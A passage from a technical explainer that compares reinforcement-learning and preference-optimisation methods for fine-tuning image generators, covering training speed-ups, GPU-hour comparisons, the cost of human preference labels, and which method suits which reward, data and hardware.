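The scores in the OP-GRPO paper suggest a smaller saving on images. The paper reports that Flow-GRPO ran for 1,600 steps and had a best GenEval score of 0.95. OP-GRPO had reached only 0.88 after 1,020 steps, or 64% of that run. On text rendering, OP-GRPO's accuracy was 0.81 after 720 steps, or 45% of the run, compared with Flow-GRPO's best of 0.92. The 34.2% figure could still hold if "final performance" means something lower than these best scores. OP-GRPO was clearly ahead at equal step counts, since Flow-GRPO had reached 0.68 on GenEval after 1,020 steps and 0.70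 on text rendering after 720.

Reusing 5% of samples made training converge only 23.1% faster. Raising this to 25% sped up learning further but made training less stable and could cause it to diverge.

### Why speed-ups do not convert

Hardware varies a lot between papers. Prabhudesai and colleagues used four A100 GPUs, so AlignProp's 48 minutes amount to 3.2 GPU-hours and DDPO's 23 hours to about 92. Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on 24 A800s. The 956 GPU-hours reported for Flow-GRPO on PickScore in the AWM experiments would take about 40 hours on 24 GPUs. The likelihood-estimation study used H100s.

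These numbers are hard to compare because none of the units represents a fixed amount of computation. An iteration can contain any number of images and weight updates. A GPU-hour on a B200 provides more computation than one on an A800, and far more if the method can use FP4. Elapsed time also depends on how many GPUs a team has and how efficiently the code uses them. DiffusionNFT's headline speed-up of up to 25 times is measured in elapsed time and AWM's 34.7 times in GPU-hours, so the larger number doesn't show that AWM is faster.

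Sol-RL's speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. Besides the speed-ups of 2.3 and 1.6 times on FLUX.1-dev, Li and colleagues report that Sol-RL reached the same reward as ordinary DiffusionNFT 1.9 to 4.6 times faster across their experiments. Ordinary DiffusionNFT presumably draws only 24 images per prompt. If sampling time is proportional to the number of images, one of its rounds on FLUX.1-dev would take about 136 seconds, compared with 169 for Sol-RL. Sol-RL would then take longer per round but less time overall, because the model improves more in each round.

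Comparing methods at the same number of GPU-hours on the same hardware is fairer, although the result still depends on how well each team tunes the baselines. Li and colleagues did this by training FLUX.1-dev with ImageReward as the reward. DanceGRPO reached a score of 1.49, Flow-GRPO 1.53, AWM and DiffusionNFT both 1.67, and Sol-RL 1.76. These scores measure how well each method optimised its reward and don't show whether the images improved.

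### Prompts, pairs and labels

Reward backpropagation and both kinds of RL need prompts and a way to score images. Prompts are easy to produce. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 training prompts for text rendering, and generated their GenEval prompts by filling in templates. Offline DPO instead needs labelled image pairs, which take far more work to collect.

The table's estimate of that work assumes an illustrative 15 seconds per judgement. Ranking several images at once takes less time per pair, because an ordering of five images contains ten pairs. Careful checking takes longer.

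| Source of judgements | Year | Judgements | Hours at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO, ten rounds | 2023 | 40,000 | 170 |
| ImageReward | 2023 | 136,892 | 570 |
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | 2023 | 583,747 | 2,400 |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | 798,090 | 3,300 |
| Pick-a-Pic, second version | 2023 | Over 800,000 | Over 3,300 |
| Arena votes for FLUX.2-dev's reward | 2026 | About 5 million | 21,000 |

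The second version of Pick-a-Pic would cost about $50,000 in labour alone at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. Like Arena, it relied on users who chose between images for their own prompts, so much of the cost went into running a service that people wanted to use. SenseNova-U1.5 used about 120,000 filtered pairs for the DPO stage of its infographic expert, which suggests that a specialised skill needs fewer pairs.

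A team that downloads Pick-a-Pic avoids all of this, but the image pairs come from old generators. Any new pairs the team collects from its own model will also become outdated as the model improves.

Learned rewards also depend on human preference labels. Someone who trains with PickScore needs no new labelled pairs only because Pick-a-Pic users had already made hundreds of thousands of choices. A team that needs its own reward model may not need millions of votes, since 100,000 produced most of the improvement in the FLUX.2-dev experiments. At 15 seconds each, 100,000 votes would take about 420 hours, which a small team may be able to manage.

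Rule-based rewards also depend indirectly on labelled data, because GenEval's object detector and the text reader were both trained on labelled images. These tools already exist for common objects and printed text, but to reward something like correct anatomy in medical drawings, a team might first have to label examples and train a detector.

### Matching a method to the resources

The available reward and data usually narrow the choice before hardware does. The table assumes LoRA in every row.

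| Family | Reward | Data | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward backpropagation | Differentiable, or a learned surrogate | Prompts | One GPU can be enough for a small generator; it must also fit the decoder and reward model in the backward pass |
| Preference optimisation, offline | None during training | Labelled pairs, ideally from a similar or better generator | The lightest option: any GPU that can fine-tune the generator |
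| Group-based online RL | Any score, including counts and pass-or-fail checks | Prompts | Suits several GPUs, because every round needs fresh images; guidance doubles the cost |
| Forward-process RL | Any score, including counts and pass-or-fail checks | Prompts | Also suits several GPUs, but usually needs fewer rounds; Blackwell GPUs allow FP4 sampling |
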